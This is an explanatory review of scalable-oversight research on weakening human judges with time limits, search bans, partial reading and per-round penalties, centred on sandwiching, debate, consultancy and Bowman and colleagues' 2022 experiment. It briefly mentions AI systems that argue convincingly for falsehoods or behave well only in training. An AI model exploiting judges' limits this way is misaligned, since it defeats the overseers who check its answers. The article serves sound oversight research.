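# Limiting judges' time, tools and reading to imitate weaker oversight of AI

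## Why researchers weaken judges on purpose

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. It matters because companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they rate highly. The ratings are useful only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once a model writes code or medical advice that its raters cannot check, training rewards answers that convince them, whether or not those answers are correct.

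Researchers have proposed several methods to help the judge, the person or model that decides whether an AI system's answer is right. Most of these methods use AI, for example by having a second system criticize the first. To test whether a method works, experimenters often weaken their judges on purpose by limiting their time, forbidding web search, or letting them read only part of the material.

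An experiment on oversight needs questions with known right answers, so that researchers can tell whether the judge decided correctly. It also needs an AI system that can work out more than the judge can, because otherwise the judge has no use for the oversight method. These requirements are hard to meet together, because if the system surpasses everyone, no one can write the answer key. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, observed that with the systems of their day, oversight techniques were often both unnecessary and cumbersome. So researchers deliberately create a gap between what the judge can work out unaided and what the AI system can. They also have little evidence from practice, since according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading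 AI company using such oversight methods in production.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed the design that most of these experiments draw on. Cotra started from GPT-3, a language model trained on a vast amount of text about illness and treatment. By default, GPT-3 continued a prompt as a random internet user might, rather than giving the best medical advice it could. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

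Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and then finding a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, people who cannot code could oversee the writing of short computer programs, and people who are fluent in only English or only French, with at most a dictionary for the other language, could oversee translation between the two.

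A sandwiching experiment has three parties. The judges understand what the task is and want to do it well, but lack some knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge or skill, but may not apply it faithfully. The experts can do the task and can recognize when someone else has done it.

In the version Bowman and colleagues set out, the judges work with the model until they are satisfied that it performs reliably. They may not consult the experts or use anything the experts have written, because otherwise the experiment would show only that people can supervise a model when they have experts to help them, which is not in doubt. The experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they mark the result. If the judges have fallen short, the researchers revise the method and start another round.

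Cotra's argument for expecting the results to hold for stronger systems also depends on this rule. If a method works in several subjects, for judges of varying ability, and with no expert knowledge built into the tools, Cotra sees no particular reason for it to stop working when the model moves from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This argument relies on continuity, so it gets weaker the further the model's abilities are from those of the people in the experiment. Cotra also concedes that the design does not directly address a model that behaves well only because it knows it is in training.

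One commenter on Cotra's post doubted that the problem was tractable. They compared it to a business owner, who knows what a contract is for, drafting it with a lawyer, who knows the law. People have been in this position for centuries, yet the commenter still expected that an owner who also knew the law would get a much better contract.

Experimenters have mostly run a reduced version of the design. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer key of an existing test. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) did the same, and also replaced the human judges with language models weaker than the ones they judged. An answer key is cheap and settles which answer is right, but it cannot show how well an expert would have done with the same model, so researchers cannot make one of the comparisons Cotra had in mind. *Steering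 LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the fuller idea, applying it to people without software training who try to get a model to write down what they want from a program.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate is one of two methods that recur throughout this research. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question over a fixed number of rounds, and a judge who has followed the exchange decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

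In consultancy, experimenters assign one AI system an answer to argue for, right or wrong, and the judge can question the system before deciding whether to believe it. Researchers use this setup to imitate a bad case of ordinary human feedback, in which the rater hears only one side and cannot tell true from false.

Ordering a model to defend a wrong answer keeps a judge from scoring well by blindly trusting the model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) explains this with a thought experiment in which the AI system chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. When the researchers let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on grade-school math problems, it picked the correct one more than 90 percent of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score very well without providing any oversight.

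Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time closes that loophole, but it also makes consultancy easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in discussing their own results that a judge who hears only the wrong side on half the questions is at a large disadvantage to one who always hears both. A finding that debate beats consultancy is therefore weaker evidence for debate than it sounds, and comparing debate with a judge who gets no help is a harder test.

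### Floor, ceiling and gap recovered

A judge who scores 70 percent after reading a debate has gained a lot if the same judge would have scored 50 percent alone, and has lost something if the unaided score would have been 75. Researchers therefore measure two reference points. The floor is the accuracy of the weakened judges without help. The ceiling is the accuracy of experts, or of the same judges with nothing held back. The gap recovered is the share of the distance between them that an oversight method closes:

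gap recovered = (assisted accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns and colleagues (2023) trained large models on labels from smaller ones. They took the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the large model would have reached with correct labels, then calculated what fraction of it the large model had closed. The same fraction can be calculated for judges. With a floor of 50 percent, a ceiling of 90 and an assisted accuracy of 70, the method has recovered (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), or half the gap. A result of 1 would mean that the help had made up for everything the judges lacked, and a negative result would mean that it had misled them.

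When the floor and ceiling are close together, noise can change the fraction of the gap recovered a lot. If only 5 points separate them, a chance swing of 2 points in assisted accuracy moves the fraction by 0.4. The fraction also depends on how severely the experimenters weakened the judge. If a gentler time limit in the example above had put the floor at 60 instead of 50, the same assisted accuracy of 70 would count as a third of the gap instead of half. In a real experiment the assisted accuracy would probably shift too, but not necessarily by the amount needed to keep the fraction the same. Comparing two studies by this fraction alone is therefore risky, and it is better to look at the floor, ceiling and assisted accuracies.

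Reference points are easy to find in the reading tests that Kenton and colleagues ran. The judge answers questions about an article once without seeing it (the floor) and once with the whole article (the ceiling). Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this floor is a weak baseline. A judge who reads a debate about a hidden article learns some of what the article contains, while a judge working alone does not, so part of the gain comes from having more information.

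### The handicaps

A handicap is a limit on time, tools, search or reading that experimenters impose on a judge to create a capability gap. Researchers have used six kinds, which do not all remove the same thing.

A time limit restricts how much judges can read and check. They keep all their knowledge and skill but have to stop before using them fully, as in the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which allowed five minutes for questions about a story of about 5,000 words. A milder method is to let judges take as long as they like but lower their pay or score for each extra minute. This gives them less incentive to be thorough, and they decide for themselves where to save time.

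A judge who cannot search the web cannot look up facts they don't remember or check a claim against an independent source. The second limit may matter more when an AI system is arguing for a falsehood. Without a calculator or a way to run code, a judge also lacks quick, reliable computation, so they may follow every step of an argument and still be unable to confirm that the final number is right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created this kind of gap by giving a calculator to the models that argued but not to the model that judged.

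Showing judges only part of a text takes away evidence but doesn't weaken their reasoning about the part they see, which complicates the results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate loses much of its advantage once judges can see the passage. This suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters supplying evidence rather than from better checking.

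A cap on queries lets the judge look anywhere in the material, but only in a limited number of places, so the judge can't check everything. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this limit, in which the judge may read only a certain number of bits from the question and both sides' arguments combined. The "debate query complexity" of a problem is the smallest number of bits that still lets an honest debater always lead the judge to the correct answer, whatever the opponent does. The transcript can be far longer than what the judge reads.

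### Handicapped judges and judges who do not know

Experimenters can also create a capability gap by choosing judges who lack the relevant knowledge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this with 507 people and ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most of the public, such as mirror life, which would consist of organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Before reading any argument, the human judges picked the true statement out of a pair 48.49 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Experimenters can remove a handicap such as a five-minute time limit, but they can't turn a layperson into a biologist by the end of the session. The distinction is less clear for simple facts, which a layperson may be able to look up, so an experimenter who wants to preserve the ignorance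 has to ban search too.

### Why handicaps appeal

The obvious reason to weaken judges is cost. A sandwiching experiment in its original form needs specialists in every subject it covers, and they are expensive and hard to recruit. Weakening a judge takes only a timer or a hidden document. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested doing this by giving people who could solve a task too little time to solve it.

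Researchers can also adjust a handicap in small steps. They can give judges five minutes, then ten, then thirty, and see how accuracy changes, but they can't adjust a person's knowledge of chemistry that precisely. Cotra's argument about stronger systems implies that methods should work for judges at several levels of ability, and handicaps are one way to create those levels.

These limits are also reversible. When researchers lift them, the person who served as the weak judge can serve as the expert, so differences in talent or diligence between two groups of people don't distort the measured gap between weak and expert judgment. But answering a question once affects how a person answers it again, so experimenters have to give each person different questions in the two roles or have them answer under the limits first.

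Even researchers who use such limits describe them as stand-ins. Kenton and colleagues call judges who see only quotations from a text "artificially" limited. They argue that superhuman systems will probably differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge at once, not just in what they have read. Carro and colleagues call every existing way of creating a gap between judge and AI, including their own, an imperfect proxy.

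The main worry about time limits is that a rushed judge may not resemble a less able one. Rushed judges skip checks they could have made, while less able judges may make the checks and get them wrong. A method that helps rushed judges could therefore do little for less able ones, and the only way to find out is to compare the mistakes each group makes.

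## The first sandwiching experiment: a five-minute clock and no web search

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, were the first to test Cotra's proposal, in 2022. They wanted to know whether any existing task and model met its conditions, which were that careful people do badly at the task alone and much better with the model's help. They handicapped people differently on two multiple-choice tests, with a five-minute clock on one and no web search or other outside resources on the other.

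### Two tests and two handicaps

For the timed test, Bowman and colleagues used questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), whose question writers had read each story or article in full. They estimate that a story runs to about 5,000 words and takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, after which the software submitted whatever answer they had selected. The instructions told them to skim or spot-check the story rather than read it from start to finish, and to ask the model for help.

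The other test, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), consists largely of practice questions for high-school, university and professional exams. One question in the experiment asked whether a deed's restriction on lot sizes was an easement or one of three kinds of covenant. This test had no time limit, but participants working alone could not use web search or any other outside help.

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained with RLHF to be helpful. On QuALITY, it received the whole story at the start. On both tests, participants decided what to ask and could reset the conversation to remove the model's earlier answers from its input. Resets were useful because the model tended not to contradict what it had already said.

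Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited five participants for each test and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 alone. They saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of using the model worked. People overseeing a system that outperforms them would not get that feedback. Because the assisted questions came first, anything participants learned would have raised their unaided scores and made the model look less helpful. They do not seem to have learned much, since their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7 percent between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

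### What the participants gained

The human scores below are averages over four of the five people on each test, because Bowman and colleagues excluded the fifth. For its best score, the model reasoned step by step about each question 20 times, and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, chose which reasoning to use.

| Accuracy (percent) | QuALITY, five minutes | MMLU, no outside resources |
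|---|---|---|
| Person alone (floor) | 48.6 | 57.2 |
| Model, asked directly | 59.2 | 57.2 |
| Model, best score | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| Person with model | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Ceiling | 93.5 | 90.0 |

People working with the model beat its best score by about 10 points on both tests. The gap recovered follows from the floor, the assisted score and the ceiling:

QuALITY: (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 / 44.9, or about 63 percent

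MMLU: (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 18.2 / 32.8, or about 55 percent

With 100 questions per condition, chance could move any of the human scores by several points but is unlikely to explain gains of 28 and 18.

However, some of the gain required no oversight. Someone who copied the model's best answers would have recovered 41 percent of the gap on QuALITY and 26 percent on MMLU. Working with the model let people recover another 22 percent of the gap on QuALITY and 30 percent on MMLU.

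Both ceilings are also less reliable than they look. For QuALITY, Pang and colleagues had three people answer each of 367 questions, with no time limit, and took the majority answer. The ceiling therefore reflects the performance of a small group, while the floor reflects that of an average individual. Bowman and colleagues also pooled their four participants' answers, weighting each by the person's stated confidence, which allows a fairer comparison. The pooled score on QuALITY rose from 50.0 percent without the model to 86.0 percent with it, or 83 percent of the way to the ceiling. On MMLU it rose from 66.0 to 78.0 percent, or halfway to the ceiling. The pooled MMLU score without the model already matched the model's best score, so the model was more capable than the individuals but not more capable than the group.

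*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) estimated the MMLU ceiling by combining real test-takers' 95th-percentile scores with an "educated guess" for exams that had no such figures. The floor depends heavily on whom researchers recruit. Crowdworkers with no specialist knowledge had earlier scored 34.5 percent, while Surge AI's participants scored 57.2 percent.

### The participants who did too well

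The two people Bowman and colleagues excluded had scored far above everyone else without help, one with 89 percent on QuALITY and the other with 84 percent on MMLU. The researchers could not completely rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the pair suggested that the first was exceptionally talented at speed-reading and the second at trivia. They excluded the pair because sandwiching requires judges who lack something the model can provide.

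That is a reasonable rule for a sandwiching experiment, but the QuALITY exclusion also shows that a time limit weakens some judges more than others. With five minutes, four people answered about half the questions correctly, while a fifth person scored within 5 points of the untimed ceiling. Reading 5,000 words in that time would take 1,000 words a minute, three to six times the pace Bowman and colleagues expected, so the fifth participant may instead have been very good at skimming.

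Putting the fast reader back changes the floor:

floor = (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 = 56.7 percent

If assisted accuracy stays at 76.8 percent, the share of the gap recovered becomes (76.8 − 56.7) / (93.5 − 56.7), or about 55 percent instead of 63. For MMLU, the same calculation gives 47 percent instead of 55.

Holding assisted accuracy fixed probably exaggerates the fall, because a fast reader would presumably also do well with the model. If this person had scored 89 percent with help too, the assisted average would rise to 79.2 percent and the share of the gap recovered would be 61 percent. Bowman and colleagues published only this person's unaided score, so the true figure is unknown.

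The time limit also affects the floor, so the researchers partly determined their headline number when they chose five minutes and then kept only the people for whom that was too short. They acknowledge that dropping the strongest participants made it harder to notice people whom the model does not help.

### How people worked under the clock

Conversations on QuALITY averaged 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets, compared with 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets on MMLU. Bowman and colleagues think the time limit explains much of the difference.

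On MMLU, participants learned to ask the model about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation after each one, and to look for signs of uncertainty or inconsistency in its answers. They also asked for definitions and specific facts before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer would not sway them early on. They came to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

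QuALITY participants seldom used the true-or-false method, perhaps because they had no time for it. They mostly used the model as a search tool. They asked it to quote the passage containing the answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. When the model paraphrased, they searched for a distinctive term from its reply, such as "radium gun", and read the text around it.

It is hard to tell how much of this the clock caused, because nobody used the model on QuALITY without a time limit. The tests also require different kinds of checking. A QuALITY participant with the story on screen can verify a quotation in seconds, while an MMLU participant who doesn't know the subject can do little except question the model again.

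Even the difference in turns is doubtful. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and counted only the human turns. Their figures work out to about 4.8 turns on MMLU and 4.5 on QuALITY, almost no difference. The near absence of resets on QuALITY is better evidence that people with the time limit did less cross-examination.

The timed participants also seem to have known they were doing badly. On QuALITY without the model, they reported an average confidence of 38 percent and got 49 percent of the questions right. With the model, their confidence rose to 75 percent, close to their accuracy. On MMLU, their confidence rose from 54 percent to 80 percent, which was more than their accuracy justified.

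### Checking the model or deferring to it

Bowman and colleagues suggested that careful questioning helped participants get more out of the model, but Recchia and colleagues doubt this for MMLU. In the original data, participants took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and a replication by the same team showed a wider difference. This pattern would arise if people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People also tend to talk longer about hard questions, so the result does not show that questioning the model did harm. On QuALITY, the number of turns had no clear relationship with accuracy.

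Some rough arithmetic shows how far deferring could have taken them. Suppose that participants on MMLU either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four choices. To score 57.2 percent alone, they would have needed to know about 43 percent of the answers. If they had copied the model on the other 57 percent, and it was right 57.2 percent of the time on those too, they would have scored:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756, or about 76 percent

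Participants actually scored 75.4 percent on MMLU. The same calculation gives 72 percent on QuALITY, somewhat below the actual 76.8, though chance could explain a difference of that size. The calculation probably overstates how well deferring to the model would work, because questions that people find hard are often hard for the model too. But it shows that participants could have reached their MMLU score without being good at catching the model's mistakes.

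To test judges who know very little, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people and asked each four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants could question it freely but could not search the web. They scored about 55 percent before the conversation and 71 percent after it, less than the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers.

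People in the 2022 experiment had knowledge and skills the model lacked, which helps explain why they beat it. Judges of a system that is better than them at everything would have much less to contribute, so the 2022 results may overstate how well such judges would do.

### Limitations that Bowman and colleagues list

Besides the exclusions and the feedback after each question, Bowman and colleagues give several reasons not to trust their method with more capable systems. Each question had one clear right answer, unlike much of the work people want AI systems to do. They also did not further train the model on what participants had learned from it, as the full sandwiching design would allow. Multiple-choice questions like these are common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained on the task, whereas oversight matters most when a system's task is unlike its training. And questioning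 a model directly draws out only the information it readily gives, which may not be everything it has learned.

People using the method can also be confidently wrong. Of the pooled answers with the maximum confidence of 99 percent, 12 percent were wrong on QuALITY and 19 percent on MMLU. One participant had to say which style of leadership got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. They put the choices to the model as true-or-false questions in separate conversations, much as the successful participants recommended. The model rejected the correct answer, authoritarian leadership, and the participant chose democratic leadership. Cross-examination is little use when a model makes the same mistake consistently, and participants who knew little about a subject had few other ways to check its answers.

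### A model that belongs to history

Newer models now far outperform the 52-billion-parameter model. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full QuALITY texts, and it answered 91.2 percent of the questions correctly. That is close to the ceiling and well above what people and the older model achieved together. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) lists 15 models that score above 87 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices per question.

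These tests can therefore hardly be used to study a model that is better than the judges but clearly worse than experts. A participant who copied all of GPT-4o's answers on QuALITY would recover (91.2 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6), or about 95 percent of the gap, without checking anything. A stricter time limit would not solve this, because it would lower the judges' score without changing the distance between the model and the experts.

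## Choosing a time limit

Judges need enough time to do more than guess, but too much time may leave no capability gap to study. Bowman and colleagues settled on five minutes for QuALITY. Other researchers using the same test have allowed 45 seconds, 90 seconds or five minutes per judgment, and one team set no time limit but penalized judges for every extra round of debate.

### Too short to read

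Pang and colleagues needed a time limit while building QuALITY. They wanted questions that people could answer only by understanding a whole text, and the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks). If people could find an answer by skimming or searching for a keyword, a language model probably could too, so the researchers tested whether people could answer the questions that way.

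Five annotators attempted each question. They first read the question and its four answer options, with no time limit and no text on screen, then pressed a button to reveal the text. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords before it disappeared, and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. If most of the five failed, Pang and colleagues labeled the question hard. They discarded questions that untimed readers found ambiguous, so a question was not labeled hard just because it was confusing. Hard questions make up 49.9 percent of the 6,737 in the final test.

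People might also fail a 45-second test because they are not trying. To rule this out, the researchers made one question in every ten a catch question that people could answer in the time allowed, such as who spoke a line they could find with a single search. Annotators got 83.8 percent of the catch questions right, compared with 48.2 percent of the real ones. They earned $2.25 for each set of ten questions plus 20 cents per correct answer, which also gave them a reason to try. The question writers, by contrast, earned $1.20 for each question that most timed annotators missed, provided that untimed readers found it clear and agreed with the writer's answer.

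The hard questions in QuALITY are hard to answer quickly. When Pang and colleagues gave new readers unlimited time, the majority answer was right on 89.1 percent of the hard questions and 97.0 percent of the others. Readers thought that 26.1 percent of the hard questions required at least a third of the text, not much more than the 21.7 percent for the others. Many hard questions may therefore depend on a short passage that is difficult to find by keyword. But speed is not the whole explanation, because models that could not see the text also did worse on the hard questions. The best of these models answered 38.2 percent of the hard questions correctly, compared with 43.3 percent of all questions.

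The label also depends on how practiced the annotators were. Their accuracy rose from 39.5 percent in the first round of data collection to 58.4 percent in the last, probably because they got better at searching. If five annotators answered independently, each with the average accuracy for the round, the chance that at least three would miss a question would fall from 69 percent in the first round to 35 percent in the last. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true change was probably smaller, but some questions labeled hard would have been labeled easy a few rounds later.

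A limit this short is meant to leave no time to read the text, so that everyone has to search it. It works better for building a test than for studying oversight, because judges in an oversight study also need time to read what the AI system tells them.

### Adding up pilot timings

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, wanted to be sure that judges had enough time. Their judges read arguments for two possible answers to a QuALITY question and made a first judgment, then read counter-arguments and made a second. The researchers ran a pilot with 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best, and based the time limit on how long those 16 had taken.

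In the pilot, judges read the first arguments with no time limit and without seeing the story. The median time was 73 seconds, and the third quartile, which a quarter of the times exceeded, was 101 seconds. At the end they could look at the story for up to five minutes. The median for that step was 117 seconds and the third quartile was 195. In the main experiment judges would have the arguments and the story on screen together, so the researchers set a limit close to the sum of the two third quartiles:

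101 + 195 = 296 seconds, or about 5 minutes

A limit calculated this way rarely constrains judges. The two medians add up to 190 seconds, so a typical judge would finish with more than a third of the time left. If the judges who were slow with the arguments were also slow with the story, about a quarter of first judgments would take longer than 296 seconds. If the two times were unrelated, the share would probably be a little smaller, because judges who were slow with the arguments would often take an ordinary amount of time with the story. Judges got another five minutes for the second judgment, although they had already read the first arguments and looked through the story. In the pilot, reading the counter-arguments had taken a median of 56 seconds.

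The generous limit made the comparison fairer. Some judges saw only quotations from the story, while others also saw arguments, and a tight limit would have penalized the second group for having more to read. But a limit based on how long people take without one does little to create a capability gap. To stop most judges early, Parrish and colleagues could have added the first quartiles instead, 49 and 54 seconds, and allowed 103 seconds.

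### Working from reading speed

Researchers can also estimate how much of a text judges will get through before recruiting any. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at an average of 260 words a minute, with most between 200 and 320. The share of a 5,000-word story that someone can read in five minutes is therefore:

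260 × 5 / 5,000 = 0.26, or 26 percent

The figure is 20 percent at the slow end of the normal range of reading speeds and 32 percent at the fast end. Reading the whole story at the average speed takes about 19 minutes.

Judges short of time are likely to skim or scan, though. Brysbaert reports older estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver of 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning to find particular words. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, an eye-tracking study, medical students read short case descriptions at 202 words a minute and skimmed them at 471, close to Carver's estimate. The table applies these speeds to limits of 40 seconds (used in QuALITY), 90 seconds, three minutes (later used by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues) and five minutes.

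| Share of a 5,000-word story covered | 40 seconds | 90 seconds | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (260 words a minute) | 3% | 8% | 16% | 26% |
| Skimming (450) | 6% | 14% | 27% | 45% |
| Scanning (650) | 9% | 20% | 39% | 65% |

The share of the story a judge can read roughly indicates how likely they are to find the evidence. If the answer depends on one randomly placed passage, someone who reads for five minutes has about a 26 percent chance of reaching it. If it depends on two passages in unrelated places, the chance of reaching both is about 7 percent. A good search term raises these chances a lot, as the catch questions in QuALITY showed, so the same limit hinders judges much more on questions with no obvious search term.

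The calculation should also include whatever else the judge has to read. In an earlier experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges 90 seconds with a QuALITY story, after pilots with 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Some judges also saw an argument for each answer, of up to 500 characters, with an average of 2.4 quotations of up to 250 characters each. At full length, the two sides would come to:

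2 × (500 + 2.4 × 250) = 2,200 characters

At their maximum length, the arguments from both sides total about 370 words, assuming six characters a word including the space, and take about 85 seconds to read. A judge who read arguments of that length in full would have had almost none of the 90 seconds left for the story. Many arguments were presumably shorter, but the limit was still much tighter for these judges than for those who saw only the story.

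A limit based on reading speed is easy to adjust for texts of other lengths. Five minutes for 5,000 words becomes one minute for 1,000. This kind of limit is less useful for mathematics or computer code, where judges may spend most of their time thinking about a few lines.

### Charging for each extra round

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, set no time limit. Their judges followed debates about QuALITY stories they could not see, apart from passages the debaters quoted, and decided after each round whether to hear another. One round could reveal up to 1.8 percent of a story on average, so a judge who never stopped could in principle see the whole of it. To prevent this, the researchers charged for each extra round when they calculated a judge's score:

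score = log2(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Before the penalty for continuing, a judge who was certain of the correct answer scores 0, one who gave it 50 percent scores −1, and one who gave it 25 percent scores −2. The penalty depends only on the number of rounds, so judges cannot reduce it by misstating their confidence. Their average score is highest when they report what they believe.

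The formula implies a rule for when to stop. Suppose the judge is calibrated, meaning that answers to which they give 90 percent turn out to be right 90 percent of the time. If they now give one answer a probability q, the score they can expect before the charge is

q × log2(q) + (1 − q) × log2(1 − q)

Without its minus sign, this number is the judge's uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit at 50 percent confidence, 0.469 bits at 90 percent and 0 at 100 percent. Each bit of uncertainty the judge expects to lose therefore raises their expected score by one point. Another round lowers the score by 0.05 points, so a judge who plans to stop after it should continue only if they expect it to remove more than 0.05 bits.

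For example, a judge who is 90 percent sure of answer A expects a rebuttal in the next round. They think there is a five-in-six chance that it will fail, which would raise their confidence in A to 98 percent, and a one-in-six chance that it will succeed, which would lower it to 50 percent. These average out at 90 percent, as they must, because a judge who expected to become surer of A should be surer already. The uncertainty would be 0.141 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second:

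expected uncertainty = 5/6 × 0.141 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.285 bits

The round is expected to remove 0.469 − 0.285 = 0.184 bits, which is well above the charge. If the rebuttal could only move the judge to 92 percent or 80 percent, with the same chances, the expected uncertainty would be 0.455 bits. The round would then remove only about 0.014 bits, which is less than the charge, so the judge should stop.

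The rule accounts only for the next round. If a weak round is likely to lead to a decisive one, both can be worth hearing as long as they are expected to remove more than 0.10 bits of uncertainty together. But a judge who is more than about 99.4 percent sure has less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty left, so further debate can't remove enough to justify the 0.05-bit charge for another round. A judge who starts at 50 percent has only 1 bit of uncertainty, which equals the charge for 20 rounds, and so should never plan to hear 20 extra rounds.

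Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 per round because a judge who was 90 percent confident would gain from another round that raised their confidence by just 2 points. They expected this to keep judges going until they were very sure. Instead, judges often stopped too soon, and in 25 percent of the debates they got wrong, they had heard only one round. The researchers suspect that the time and effort of another round also deterred judges, which the formula didn't account for. Judges also earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so the penalty affected only their place on a leaderboard.

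Judges also continued for rounds that were not worth the score penalty. When questioning a single human consultant, they continued for an average of 4.0 rounds and gained about 0.01 bits per round, a fifth of the penalty. Their average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have received for answering "50 percent" at the start and stopping.

In principle, charging judges for each round lets them spend more effort on questions where more evidence would help, which a fixed limit can't do. But judges then stop at different points, so they are not all equally limited. How much evidence each judge sees depends partly on patience and on how well they can predict the value of another round.

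### Rules that tighten or loosen a limit

Two experiments with the same time limit can put judges under quite different pressure, partly depending on when the clock starts. Pang and colleagues let annotators read the question before the 45 seconds began, and Parrish and colleagues did the same in both debate experiments. An average QuALITY question and its four options contain about 57 words and punctuation marks, which take up to 13 seconds to read. Reading them after the clock started would use more than a quarter of a 45-second limit but only about 4 percent of a five-minute one.

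A grace period gives judges time to choose an answer but not to check it against the text. In the single-turn experiment, the story and arguments disappeared after 90 seconds, and judges had another 30 seconds to submit an answer. If they didn't, the software submitted a blank, which the researchers counted as wrong. Pang and colleagues also counted blanks as wrong, and they warned annotators that they would lose access to further work if they left too many. Under these rules, judges are better off guessing than leaving a blank, so some of the correct answers in the data will be lucky guesses.

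How a study treats unfinished work matters more when a judge has to accept or reject an AI system's answer. *HoT* (2025) gave people two minutes per question to check a language model's reasoning. If someone ran out of time, the study recorded that they had judged the reasoning incorrect, on the grounds that a person who could not verify an answer in time probably had little confidence in it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) did the opposite. It asked law students to check whether debt-collection cases met a list of legal requirements, and when time ran out, the software marked every unfinished item as satisfied.

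These defaults change the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right. Suppose judges run out of time on 10 percent of wrong answers and accept 20 percent of the rest. If the software accepts unfinished items, the false positive rate is 0.9 × 20 + 10 = 28 percent. If it rejects them, the rate is 18 percent. The judges behave the same way in both cases, and a tighter limit would widen the difference.

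Pay can also make people stop well before time runs out. In the single-turn experiment, judges received 15 cents per task and 40 cents more for a correct answer. Parrish and colleagues calculated that someone who took 90 seconds per task and was right 65 percent of the time would earn $16.40 an hour. At the same accuracy, someone who took 60 seconds would earn $24.60. Even a judge who used all 90 seconds and was never wrong would earn only $22 an hour, less than the faster judge. The median judge submitted an answer 54 to 69 seconds after starting the timer, depending on what they were shown. People who failed too many catch questions lost access to the task, which discouraged random clicking but did not reward anyone for using the remaining time.

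The time limit may still have affected judges who finished early, because a visible countdown can make people hurry. An early submission shows that the judge didn't need or want the last few seconds, but not that they would have worked the same way without a limit.

Judges who are allowed to abstain can also save time by doing so. In the two-turn experiment, they could earn 15 cents for abstaining. The researchers later raised this to 20 cents and changed the other rewards to encourage abstention. Judges who saw only quotations then abstained on 23 percent of first judgments, up from 8 percent. A judge who is unsure with two minutes left can keep searching or abstain, and a higher reward for abstaining makes searching less attractive.

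### Time limits in 2025 and 2026

Worledge and colleagues estimate that attorneys at the Los Angeles court they studied spend an average of four minutes on each case, with a file of about 55 pages. They gave their 66 law students ten minutes per case, based on average times in a pilot, because the students were new to the work. Half of the students worked alone, and half had an AI assistant that recommended a decision on each requirement and cited the evidence. All the students saw a countdown and received the same $100 gift card however fast or well they worked.

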